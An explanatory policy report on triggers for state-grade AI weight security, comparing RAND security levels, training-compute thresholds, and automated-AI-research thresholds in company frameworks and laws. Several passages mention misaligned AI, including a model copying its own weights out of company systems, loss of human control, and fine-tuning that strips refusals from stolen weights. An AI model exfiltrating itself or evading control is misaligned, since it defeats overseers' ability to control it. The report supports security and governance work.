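# When an AI model needs state-grade weight security: compute, research automation, task length and capability indices as triggers

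## Weight theft, security levels and what a trigger must do

Model weight security protects trained AI models against theft. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run and modify the model. Some models may become so useful across an economy, and in war, that the intelligence services of powerful states will try to steal them. Protection against those services is expensive, slows research and takes years to build, so a developer may pay for it before its models need it, or start too late and have them stolen. Developers and governments therefore look for a measurable sign that a model needs this protection. Nobody can measure a model's economic and military value directly, so they have to use a proxy, which is a measurable quantity that stands in for that value. A trigger is a stated value of the proxy at which a stated level of security becomes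 required.

Many people who work on AI security worry about states. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts on what the field should do first. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets ranked highest for importance.

### What a thief gets

A language model consists of an architecture, which is a fixed plan of calculations, and weights, which are the numbers used in those calculations. Training adjusts the weights over enormous quantities of text until the model's predictions are good. The trained weights are stored in a set of files, terabytes in size for the largest models.

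In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) gave two reasons for protecting a model's weights before its other assets. First, the weights concentrate everything expensive about a model: the computing, data and improvements in method that went into training. Second, weights are more practical to protect, because nobody can memorise terabytes of them the way an engineer can memorise an architecture, and few people need to read the full weights to do their jobs.

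Stealing a model is attractive because training one costs far more than running it. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. At that price, the money spent on training GPT-4 would have bought more than 15 trillion tokens of output. Training costs have since risen, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts them at hundreds of millions of dollars for leading models. A thief also needs chips to run the copy and knowledge of the architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal.

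*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's weights from the know-how behind them. A thief can use stolen weights at once, without doing any research, but needs the know-how to build the next model and the ones after it. Weights disclose only some of that know-how, so a stolen model loses value as its owner develops better ones. According to the paper, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

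Theft also removes the safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and they filter questions and answers on the public service. The filters run on the developer's servers, so a thief who copies the weights does not get them. The refusals are part of the weights, but a little further training on chosen examples (fine-tuning) can undo them, as users of openly published models have shown many times. A thief also has no reputation, regulator or customers to consider, and the owner cannot recall the copy. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), a co-leader of an industry task force on weight protection, considers this loss of control much more damaging than the loss of intellectual property.

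As of December 2025 there was no confirmed public case of weight theft, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. However, RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, permanent leaks of models that were among the most capable of their day, citing models from Meta and the French company Mistral. The lack of confirmed thefts is weak reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the great majority of well-resourced state operations they knew of had never become public.

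### RAND's five attackers and five levels

RAND's study also supplied the scale that most later work uses. RAND interviewed 32 experts and sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It then listed 38 ways to obtain weights, from stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-in, and estimated which attacker classes could carry out each one. A security level (SL1 to SL5) is the protection that should stop the attacker class of the same number.

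| Attacker class | Size of one operation | Budget | What the matching level should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1: likely stop them |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2: likely stop most |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or one employee with access | Up to $1 million | SL3: likely stop them |
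| OC4: routine operations of leading state services | 100 specialists, one year | Up to $10 million | SL4: likely stop most |
| OC5: top-priority operations of the strongest states | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5: plausibly stop most |

The same state can appear in both of the last two rows, depending on how badly it wants the target. RAND estimates that the strongest states can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. This matters for any trigger based on a model's value, because a more valuable model is more likely to draw an OC5 operation, which has a hundred times the budget of an OC4 one.

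RAND's estimates are for single attempts. The chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds is higher, so a system that stops most operations can still lose its weights. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed is about 40%.

RAND lists measures for each level, and they get stricter across the top three. At SL3, for example, staff can work with the weights only through a software interface that makes illegitimate copying harder. At SL4, critical protections no longer rely on software, and hardware limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At SL5, the weights stay on a completely isolated network, at least when they are not serving customers. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

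The SL4 measure works because a model's answers are much smaller than its weights. A ten-gigabit connection could transfer a two-terabyte model in under half an hour. A cap of one megabyte per second would lengthen that to 23 days, but a page of text would still take only a fraction of a second. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) presents a scheme based on the same principle as a way to move from SL3 to SL4. The scheme would lengthen a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years.

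Experts agree on the lower security levels but disagree about the upper ones. Some of RAND's interviewees thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed strongly about output caps, which some considered useless and harmful to legitimate work. The levels are therefore more reliable as goals than as checklists, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses them that way, adopting RAND's goals but leaving the choice of measures open.

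As a result, "top-tier" security is ambiguous. Company policies often stop at SL4. Google recommends nothing higher for any of its thresholds, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes no higher than security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" in its recommendations to the industry, although the company also plans research into stronger protection. Both attach that level to the automation of AI research, which is the only Google threshold that calls for it. Security specialists often use "top-tier" to mean SL5. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach it, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) drafts requirements for it, beginning with those that take years to put in place. This report uses "state-grade security" for both SL4 and SL5, and names the level where the difference matters.

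### One danger or general value

Most existing triggers concern a single danger. Google's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for example, applies to a model that gives actors of low to medium resources enough help to add severe expected harm. Google considers whether the people who would gain most from that help could steal the weights, and concludes that they are unlikely to be a serious threat even at OC3. It therefore recommends "SL2+", which is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government. Google grants that states might want a model that helps with cyberattacks, but it recommends the same level, partly because automated defences could reduce the harm and partly because stronger security would slow innovation.

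A single danger can still justify SL4. Anthropic recommends roughly that level for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, because the likely users are well-funded teams. The required level depends on who would want the weights and what they could do to get them, so a severe danger does not by itself mean a high level.

This report looks for a trigger based on broad economic and military value, which concerns a different kind of model, one with near-general capability. Such a model can do most kinds of cognitive work well enough to matter to a whole economy or armed force. The likely thief is a state, and the harm is a shift in wealth and power, which may happen without any attack. General value is also harder to test for than weapons capability. Evaluators can test a weapons threshold by writing a scenario and measuring how much the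 model helps, but no single scenario represents value spread over thousands of occupations and uses. This report therefore considers proxies such as training compute or the length of task that a model can complete.

### The if-then form

Both kinds of trigger have the same form: if a model reaches X, then security Y is required. This form has become common in the industry. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds and weight security measures in the policies of twelve companies in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

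The "then" part of a commitment can be firm or loose. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes Anthropic's move from a firm commitment to a looser one. The company's earlier policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place in time. It now argues that some of these commitments make sense only if its competitors match them, since it would otherwise fall behind. Google may also accept a lower security level than the recommended one if, for instance, similar models elsewhere have no better protection. Even a well-chosen trigger may therefore bind no one, but the choice still matters because a bad trigger fails even if every company obeys it.

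### Four tests of a trigger

An invented trigger might require a developer to secure a model's weights at SL4 if the model passes eight of a country's ten main professional licensing examinations. Four tests show this trigger's strengths and faults, and they apply equally to the real candidate triggers.

Validity is how closely the proxy tracks the value at stake. Licensing exams test some of what doctors, lawyers and engineers have to know, so the number of exams a model passes gives some information about its value. But much of these professionals' pay is for work that no exam tests, and none of the exams covers military planning, so a model could pass all ten and still be of little use to a general staff.

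The invented trigger does better on measurability, meaning how reliably someone can measure the proxy near the threshold, because examining boards publish pass marks. Even so, a model that passes seven exams and misses the eighth by one point might pass it with a better prompt, or because its training data included old questions. Real thresholds can be much vaguer. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet say in highly specific detail ahead of time which evaluations will show that a model has crossed one of its thresholds.

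Whether a trigger is timely depends on lead time, the period between deciding to reach a security level and having it in place. Suppose SL4 takes two years to build, models gain two passes a year, and theft by a state becomes a grave matter at eight passes. The trigger should then be set at four passes, because a trigger set at eight would put SL4 in place two years late. If a proxy grows by a factor of *g* each year, the lead time is *L* years and the danger line is *D*, the latest safe trigger is *D* divided by *g* to the power *L*. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, with a two-year lead time, the latest safe trigger is one twenty-fifth of the danger line.

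Specificity means that the trigger states which protection is required. The invented trigger names SL4, whereas "appropriate security" would let the developer choose. But it does not specify whether the protection must be ready before training ends or only before release, and the weights could be stolen in between. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* applies a strict version of this test, checking whether every risk threshold has a matching quantitative threshold for containment measures. Anthropic's policy at the time scored 10%. By contrast, the draft by Thiergart and colleagues describes the protection in detail, down to limits on the data leaving the enclosures that hold the weights, but lets each developer designate the capability thresholds above which its models need that protection.

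The tests can conflict. Lowering the invented trigger from eight passes to four makes it timely but less valid, since a model with four passes is further from the value that justifies the expense, and progress might stall before models reach that value. A staged trigger reduces the conflict. Four passes could require a developer to start building SL4 security, and eight could require it to be in place. Anthropic similarly suggests that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds might sensibly call for less demanding versions of its strongest protections.

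## The case for a training-compute threshold

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Governments have used training compute in more AI rules than any other proxy, usually with a threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Counting the operations

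For a language model, engineers use a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the numbers that make up the weights. For each token of training text, the chips perform about two operations per parameter to predict the next token, and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations. That is just under the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵, and training on another two trillion tokens would exceed it.

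Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 100 billion per token also comes to 9 × 10²⁴, although its weight files are ten times larger.

Training compute can also be calculated from the hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. If chips achieve 40% of full speed in practice, 12,000 of them would need about ten weeks to train the 100-billion-parameter model. An auditor can check this calculation, which relies on the data centre's records, against the formula, which relies on the developer's design.

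### What compute has in its favour

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds mainly by appealing to scaling laws, the observed relationships between a model's training compute and its loss, or the error in its predictions. More compute lowers the loss, and a model with a lower loss is usually better at practical tasks. Heim and Koessler call this correlation the most important feature of training compute and perhaps the most controversial.

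They also argue that a compute threshold would be hard for developers to get around. A company could stay below a test-score threshold by making its model do slightly worse on that test, and lose little of value. To stay below a compute threshold, it would have to train the model less, which would produce a weaker model if its methods stayed the same.

The best argument for basing weight security on training compute is that a developer can estimate compute before training begins. Capability can't be tested until there is a model, and by then there are weights to steal. A developer knows roughly how much compute a run will use because it has to reserve tens of thousands of chips and budget for them. Heim and Koessler give the example of a developer putting strong cybersecurity in place before a large run starts, to prevent theft. The EU's AI Act also relies on this advance knowledge, requiring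 a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross its compute threshold, even if training has not finished.

Outsiders can also check how much compute a developer used for training. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, so it can confirm the total without seeing the model's architecture or data. This works less well for developers that own their data centres, because a regulator would need access to their logs.

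Finally, compute tracks cost, so a compute threshold keeps small companies and universities out of scope. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips for a run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about $7 million, and for 10²⁶ about $70 million. These figures cover only the final run, not staff or experiments. However, compute has a weakness as a measure of what a thief gains. An OC5 operation can cost $1 billion, and for that money a state with the chips and know-how could train several models of 10²⁶ operations. Compute at that level is therefore a weak reason for SL5. The stronger reasons are that the state lacks the chips or know-how, or that the model can do something the state's own models cannot.

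### A filter for closer scrutiny

Even in their own proposal, Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude" proxy for risk, because compute correlates only imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. A similar chain connects compute to economic and military value. If each of its three correlations were 0.8, with independent errors, the correlation between compute and value would be only about 0.5.

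The link between loss and capability can be especially uneven. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, cites arithmetic in OpenAI's GPT-3 as an example. Early versions scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication, and scores rose well above chance only at about 2 × 10²² operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to tests that give no credit for near misses. That explanation would not help a security planner much, since a model that almost completes a task may be of little use to a thief.

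Heim and Koessler conclude that a compute threshold should be an "initial filter". A model that crosses it gets closer attention, and capability evaluations then determine which safeguards it needs. They compare this with environmental regulation in the United States, where finding a contaminant above a set concentration triggers a fuller risk assessment. They argue that requirements based on a crude proxy should be cheap and provisional, and that a better proxy can justify expensive and definitive ones.

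State-grade security is among the most expensive requirements a developer could face. On this principle, a compute threshold could oblige a developer to notify the government, describe its security and test the model, but could not by itself oblige it to reach SL4 or SL5. The paper does allow a few precautionary measures based on compute alone, provided the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. Weight security is a natural candidate, because nobody can undo a theft after an evaluation shows that the model was valuable. But a developer that has built an isolated data centre cannot recover the money by relaxing the rules inside it. A staged trigger fits the argument better. Crossing the compute threshold would start the design work and the purchases with long delivery times, and evaluations would determine whether the developer had to complete the remaining security work.

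### What the rules require

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | What it requires for weights | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ | A report to the government on physical and cyber protection | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US export classification ECCN 4E091 (January 2025) | 10²⁶; published weights exempt | A licence for export, and security conditions for storage abroad | Not enforced; the Commerce Department announced its withdrawal in May 2025 |
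| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | "Adequate" cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | In force; these duties began in August 2025 |
| EU code of practice (2025) | As in the Act | A stated security goal that names the attackers to stop | In use, but voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | A published account of how the developer secures unreleased weights | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | A similar published account | Takes effect in January 2027 |

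None of the rules in force requires SL4 or SL5. The EU's AI Act comes closest to setting a standard of protection, but it requires only "adequate" protection and doesn't define the level. The code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, is somewhat more specific. Signatories must plan for insiders, attackers outside government and any other attackers they expect. A company that expects attacks from foreign intelligence services must therefore take them into account, but the code doesn't set a level of protection against them. Models above the Act's compute threshold are also only presumed to pose systemic risk. A provider can argue that its model doesn't, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold on other criteria.

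The American state laws rely on disclosure. The California and New York bills, and a similar proposal in Michigan, all called for large developers to publish protocols explaining, among other things, their security measures (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). California and New York have since enacted their bills, and Illinois has enacted one too, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A developer with weak security can comply by describing it accurately, although publishing that description exposes the developer to criticism. The California and New York laws use revenue as well as compute to define a "large frontier developer", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

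The export classification was the only one of these rules written specifically for weights. It governed lawful transfers, so a company would have needed permission to send weights to a foreign data centre, but the rule did not protect weights against theft. Its exemption for published weights made sense, because anyone can already download them. It also exempted unpublished models weaker than the best published one.

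Since withdrawing that rule, the Commerce Department has restricted particular models without a general threshold. On June 12, 2026, it directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it had to disable both models. If the government acts case by case, it does not need a good proxy, but developers cannot foresee its orders and so cannot prepare for them.

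Congress is considering several bills with different triggers. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets its trigger at 10²⁶ operations. It would require large developers to publish how they secure nonpublic weights, and would class the theft of weights as a "critical safety incident". An earlier Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require government testing above a compute threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

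Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, introduced in July 2026, uses capability instead of compute. According to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), by the law firm King & Spalding, it covers any model that performs highly, or could after modification, on tasks that pose serious risks to security, the economy or public health. Capability is closer to what matters than compute, but a developer could not be sure before training whether the bill would cover its model. The bill would also require developers to give the National Security Agency access to the weights at least 21 days before release. If the agency took its own copy, it would need to protect that too.

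By December 2026 the leading proposals were a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would let a federal body require developers to observe limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the obvious input to limit, so the Act could be used to restrict compute as well as to set a compute threshold for which models it covers.

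### How many models cross a fixed threshold

A filter is useful only if it leaves a manageable number of models to examine. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They projected that the world's total AI compute would grow about fourfold a year and estimated the share that would go to training released models. They then divided that share among larger and smaller models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

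| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

If the number of models above each threshold grew at a constant rate between April 2025 and the end of 2028, roughly 65 would be above the EU's threshold and 11 above 10²⁶ in December 2026. These figures are interpolated, and an actual count is difficult because many developers no longer publish their training compute. In the forecast, the share of models above the EU's threshold that are also above 10²⁶ rises from about one in fifteen in April 2025 to about half by the end of 2028.

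The number of models a law covers could be higher or lower than the number above its compute threshold. Kumar and Manning point out that EU rules, for example, do not reach models available only in China but may reach companies that modify someone else's model. The number of models also overstates the cost of securing weights, because a developer can protect several models in the same data centre. Even so, a rule requiring SL4 above 10²⁶ FLOP would have covered two models in early 2025 and would cover dozens by 2028, many of them well behind the leading models.

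### Better algorithms

The best-known objection to compute thresholds is that developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps halving every eight months, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take an eighth of that, 1.25 × 10²⁵, in two years. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites a slightly slower rate, a halving every nine months, which gives 1.6 × 10²⁵. Recent progress may be faster. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. At that rate the same capability would take 6 × 10²⁴ operations after two years, which is below even the EU's threshold.

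Heim and Koessler reply that this is gradual progress across the field, not a way for one company to evade a rule, so regulators have time to adjust. They also see reasons to raise the threshold. Models just above it may prove harmless, and cheaper chips may bring small companies into scope. The number of operations that machine-learning chips delivered per dollar was doubling about every two years.

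The objection is weaker for the leading models. Their developers also use the better algorithms, but they use the compute they save to train more capable models, so their training runs still exceed the threshold. The models that fall below it come from smaller developers, who reach the same capability later. Whether such a model still needs state-grade security depends on how much its value has fallen by then.

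Efficiency gains are a bigger problem for the timing. Suppose that, with today's methods, a model becomes valuable enough to need SL4 at 10²⁷ operations, and that SL4 takes two years to build. If the compute needed halves every eight months, 1.25 × 10²⁶ operations will be enough by the time SL4 is ready. Training compute for leading models grows fivefold a year, so it rises 25-fold over the same two years. The developer therefore has to start building SL4 when its largest model has used 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the EU's threshold and 1/200 of the original 10²⁷. A threshold that low would cover many models of no interest to a foreign state.

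Regulators could instead use "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for the efficiency of the algorithms. Heim and Koessler accept that it tracks risk better, but it is much harder to measure. A regulator would have to know how good a company's secret methods were. Raw compute is attractive mainly because it can be measured without that knowledge.

### Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and distillation

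Other objections concern what the count leaves out. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Later training usually took about 1% as much compute, and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of. They knew improvements after pre-training could be worth as much as 5 to 20 times more compute, but they wanted evaluations to measure those gains.

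This advice is outdated because developers now make heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. xAI described the reinforcement learning behind Grok 4, released in July 2025, as being at the scale of pre-training. Lawmakers have mostly chosen the broader count. The FRONTIER Act includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and a recital to the EU's Act also includes synthetic data generation.

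Whether a rule applies can depend on this choice. Suppose the model that took 9 × 10²⁴ operations in pre-training then goes through reinforcement learning, where it generates two trillion tokens of attempts at tasks and learns from all of them. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and learning from it takes six, so for a model with 10¹¹ parameters this stage adds 8 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹² = 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations. The total is 1.06 × 10²⁵, so the model crosses the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ only if reinforcement learning counts.

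A broader definition of training compute still cannot include the compute that a model uses after training. Many models do better on hard problems when they write out a long chain of reasoning first. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations to write 1,000 tokens and a thousand times as many to write a million. If the extra reasoning lets the model solve a problem that it could not solve with a short answer, the weights become more valuable while the training compute stays the same. A thief needs enough chips to run the model this way, so a state with few chips would gain less. But a developer that checks a compute threshold only once, at the end of training, would miss a later rise in value from better ways of using the same weights.

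Distillation raises a different problem, because a small "student" model trained on the outputs of a larger "teacher" gains some of the teacher's abilities with little compute. Training a student with 20 billion parameters on five trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²³ operations, about one seventeenth of the EU's threshold. If the teacher uses 500 billion parameters per token, generating those tokens takes another 5 × 10²⁴. Even if a regulator counts both, the total is 5.6 × 10²⁴, which is still below the threshold.

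The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 tried to close this gap by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. For weight security, the gap may matter less than it appears from these numbers, because the distilled model is usually weaker than its teacher, which is already above the threshold. The gap matters more if a company guards the teacher closely but copies the distilled model to many less secure data centres to serve customers.

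### Moving the threshold

Most defenders of compute thresholds want the numbers revised as they become outdated. In its comments on proposals for California, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI agrees that numerical thresholds are particularly likely to become obsolete, but still supports using them because they help keep a policy narrow.

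The rules differ in who may revise the threshold and in which direction. The EU's AI Office can raise or lower its threshold. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, Congress would have to approve any change, and that might take longer than training several generations of models. The FRONTIER Act would require an official to review the threshold at least every two years, but the official could only raise it, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The official would have to consider algorithmic efficiency, but could not lower the threshold if an efficiency gain made a dangerous capability achievable with 10²⁵ operations.

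Kumar and Manning also studied thresholds that adjust automatically. One such rule would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run to date. Their median forecast is that it would capture 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, which is steady enough for a regulator to plan its staffing.

A relative threshold suits a contest between states better than a fixed one, because a state that steals a model gains most when the model is ahead of its own. But a relative threshold gives up some of the advance notice that makes compute attractive as a trigger. A developer planning a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations would be inside the rule if the largest run so far had used 10²⁷, but outside it if a competitor had secretly used 5 × 10²⁷. If the competitor then announced its run, existing models could become exempt overnight, although their weights would be as useful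 to a thief as before. A security rule could prevent this by fixing each model's status when its training begins, but the regulator would still have to know the size of every competitor's largest run.

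## The case for automated AI research as the trigger

A trigger can depend on what a model can do instead of the compute used to train it. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all call for some of their strictest security when a model can do the work of the researchers and engineers who build AI systems. This work includes proposing better training methods, writing code, running experiments and deciding what to try next. Companies are deliberately automating it. Building an automated AI researcher is part of the first of the three main goals in OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. Kahn (2026), *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports OpenAI's claim that its agents already do three days' work for every day of work by its human researchers.

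### From AI research to other dangers

Suppose a developer tests a new model and finds that it can't design a weapon or plan a military campaign. Normally, a stolen copy would have the same limits, and a thief would need years of research to get past them. But if the model can do AI research, whoever has it can run thousands of copies to build a better model, which may be able to do what the original could not. Even accurate tests of the original therefore don't put an upper bound on what its holder could soon do.

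Google recommends SL4 on the grounds that someone with unrestricted access to such a model and enough computing power could soon reach capabilities far beyond those in Google's other thresholds, which cover weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. Anthropic similarly argues that automated AI research could make all the other threats in its policy develop very quickly.

Automated research would also help stolen weights keep their value. A stolen model normally falls behind because the thief lacks the know-how to build its successors. With a model that can do AI research, the thief could work out much of that know-how and develop better models.

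The thief would need a great many chips to run the copies and test their ideas. Criminal gangs rarely have that many, but a powerful state may. The thieves who could gain most from such a model are therefore largely the ones that SL4 and SL5 should stop.

The argument depends on how quickly automated AI research would lead to other abilities. Experiments take time and chips, so thousands of copies of a model might spend most of their time waiting for results. Some abilities that matter to an economy or an army may also require data that AI research does not produce, such as records of how a factory runs or how a missile performs. Either obstacle could put years between automated research and near-general capability. Defenders of the trigger can reply that nobody can rule out a short interval. That possibility is a good reason to prepare, but evidence that the interval is short would be a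 stronger reason to pay for SL4.

### One threshold for several worries

Chris Painter of METR argued in a 2025 talk that people with different worries about AI can agree on this threshold. People who fear an engineered pandemic and those who fear a hostile state's army may never agree on which danger is greater, but both have reason to expect the danger they fear to come sooner once AI systems can do AI research.

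The companies express similar concerns in their policies. Google links its research thresholds to misuse, to misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that their developers did not intend) and to wider effects on society. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) emphasises that new capabilities could appear faster than people can oversee them, which could threaten human control of the AI system. Anthropic's threshold is broader and includes any field where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Its examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research, partly because that is easier to assess.

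People who agree on the threshold may still want different protections. Anthropic recommends that a company at this threshold restrict even its chief executive's ability to bypass its rules on using the model. Someone who fears that insiders will seize power would find that more reassuring than SL4 defences against foreign spies. Someone who fears misaligned AI might care most about monitoring the model. Weight security also helps against misaligned AI because, as Google points out, it protects against a model copying itself out of the company's systems.

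### Where the companies draw the line

Google's thresholds come from version 3.1 of its framework, published in April 2026, and Anthropic's from version 3.4 of its policy, effective from July 2026. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would develop the framework further, but it was still applying the existing levels in September.

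| Threshold | When a model reaches it | Security for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Google: acceleration level 1 | Developers have used the model to speed up AI development, and progress is substantially faster than in the past | SL3 |
| Google: automation level 1 | It can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same total cost | SL4 |
| Anthropic: automated R&D | It could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation | Roughly SL4, as a recommendation to the industry |
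| OpenAI: High | Its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | OpenAI's own "High" standard |
| OpenAI: Critical | It is a superhuman research scientist, or it produces a new model generation in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, for several months | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified a "Critical" standard |

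The differences in wording affect which models cross each threshold. Suppose a company's researchers cost $1 billion a year and a model could replace them all for $4 billion. The model would cross Anthropic's threshold but not Google's, which requires approximately comparable costs. Anthropic requires the pace of progress to double, OpenAI's Critical level requires it to be five times as fast, and Google gives no number.

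The thresholds also differ in how much warning they give. Google's acceleration level applies once people have used a model to speed up research, so staff are already working with the weights by then. Google calls for only SL3 at this level, partly because it expects the acceleration to come from whole systems, not the model alone. Anthropic's threshold applies if the company observes or expects a doubling, so Anthropic could act on a forecast. OpenAI describes its High level as a milestone by which it must have made significant progress on the security it will need at Critical. That makes High the most useful of these thresholds for a developer that needs years to build its defences.

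Google also argues that this trigger is easier to assess than others. When evaluators test whether a model can help with weapons, they have to allow for outsiders who will try harder than they did to draw out its abilities. But Google does not expect other groups to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so it can use its own progress as evidence, alongside formal tests.

The choice of SL4 is harder to defend. Anthropic wants protection even against thieves backed by top-tier states, but SL4 should stop only most of those states' routine operations. A model that could automate AI research would be an obvious target for a top-priority operation, which calls for SL5. Anthropic partly allows for this, since it would base the requirement on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible, industry-wide safety regime. SL4 might be enough if the strongest states joined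 such a regime, but without one, Anthropic's reasoning supports SL5.

### Why doubled progress means 81-fold growth

Anthropic's second route depends on doubling the rate of progress, which the company defines as making two normal years' progress in one. Its example uses effective compute, which adjusts training compute for better methods. If a developer's compute and the efficiency of its methods each grow threefold in a normal year, effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Two normal years' growth in one year would be 9 × 9 = 81-fold, not 18-fold.

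Doubling researchers' productivity has a much smaller effect. More productive researchers do not make chips arrive sooner, so compute would still grow threefold. Better methods might not arrive twice as fast either, because researchers also need chips for their experiments and may have already found the easiest improvements. If the pace of improvement in methods rises with the square root of productivity, researchers must be four times as productive to double that pace, and the effect on overall progress would be as follows.

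| Researchers' productivity | Yearly gain from better methods | Yearly growth in effective compute | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3-fold | 9-fold | Normal |
| 2 times normal | 4.7-fold | 14-fold | 1.2 times normal |
| 4 times normal | 9-fold | 27-fold | 1.5 times normal |
| 9 times normal | 27-fold | 81-fold | 2 times normal |

The gap does not depend on the square-root assumption. Even if doubling productivity made methods improve twice as fast, effective compute would grow 27-fold, well short of 81-fold. A company could truthfully report that AI had doubled its researchers' output and still be far from Anthropic's threshold.

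If SL4 takes two years to build, effective compute grows 81-fold during construction at the normal rate and 6,561-fold (81 × 81) at the doubled rate, so a developer that started building only when progress doubled would be protecting a far more capable model by the time it finished. At the fivefold speed in OpenAI's Critical level, effective compute would grow about 59,000-fold in a single year if the 2024 rate was ninefold. Construction of state-grade security therefore has to start well before a model reaches either threshold.

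### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic introduced this threshold in October 2024 for systems that could "significantly advance AI development", and has rewritten it several times since. In the October 2024 revision, it also downgraded an older threshold, for models able to replicate and adapt on their own, to a checkpoint that called for more testing and faster preparation of safeguards.

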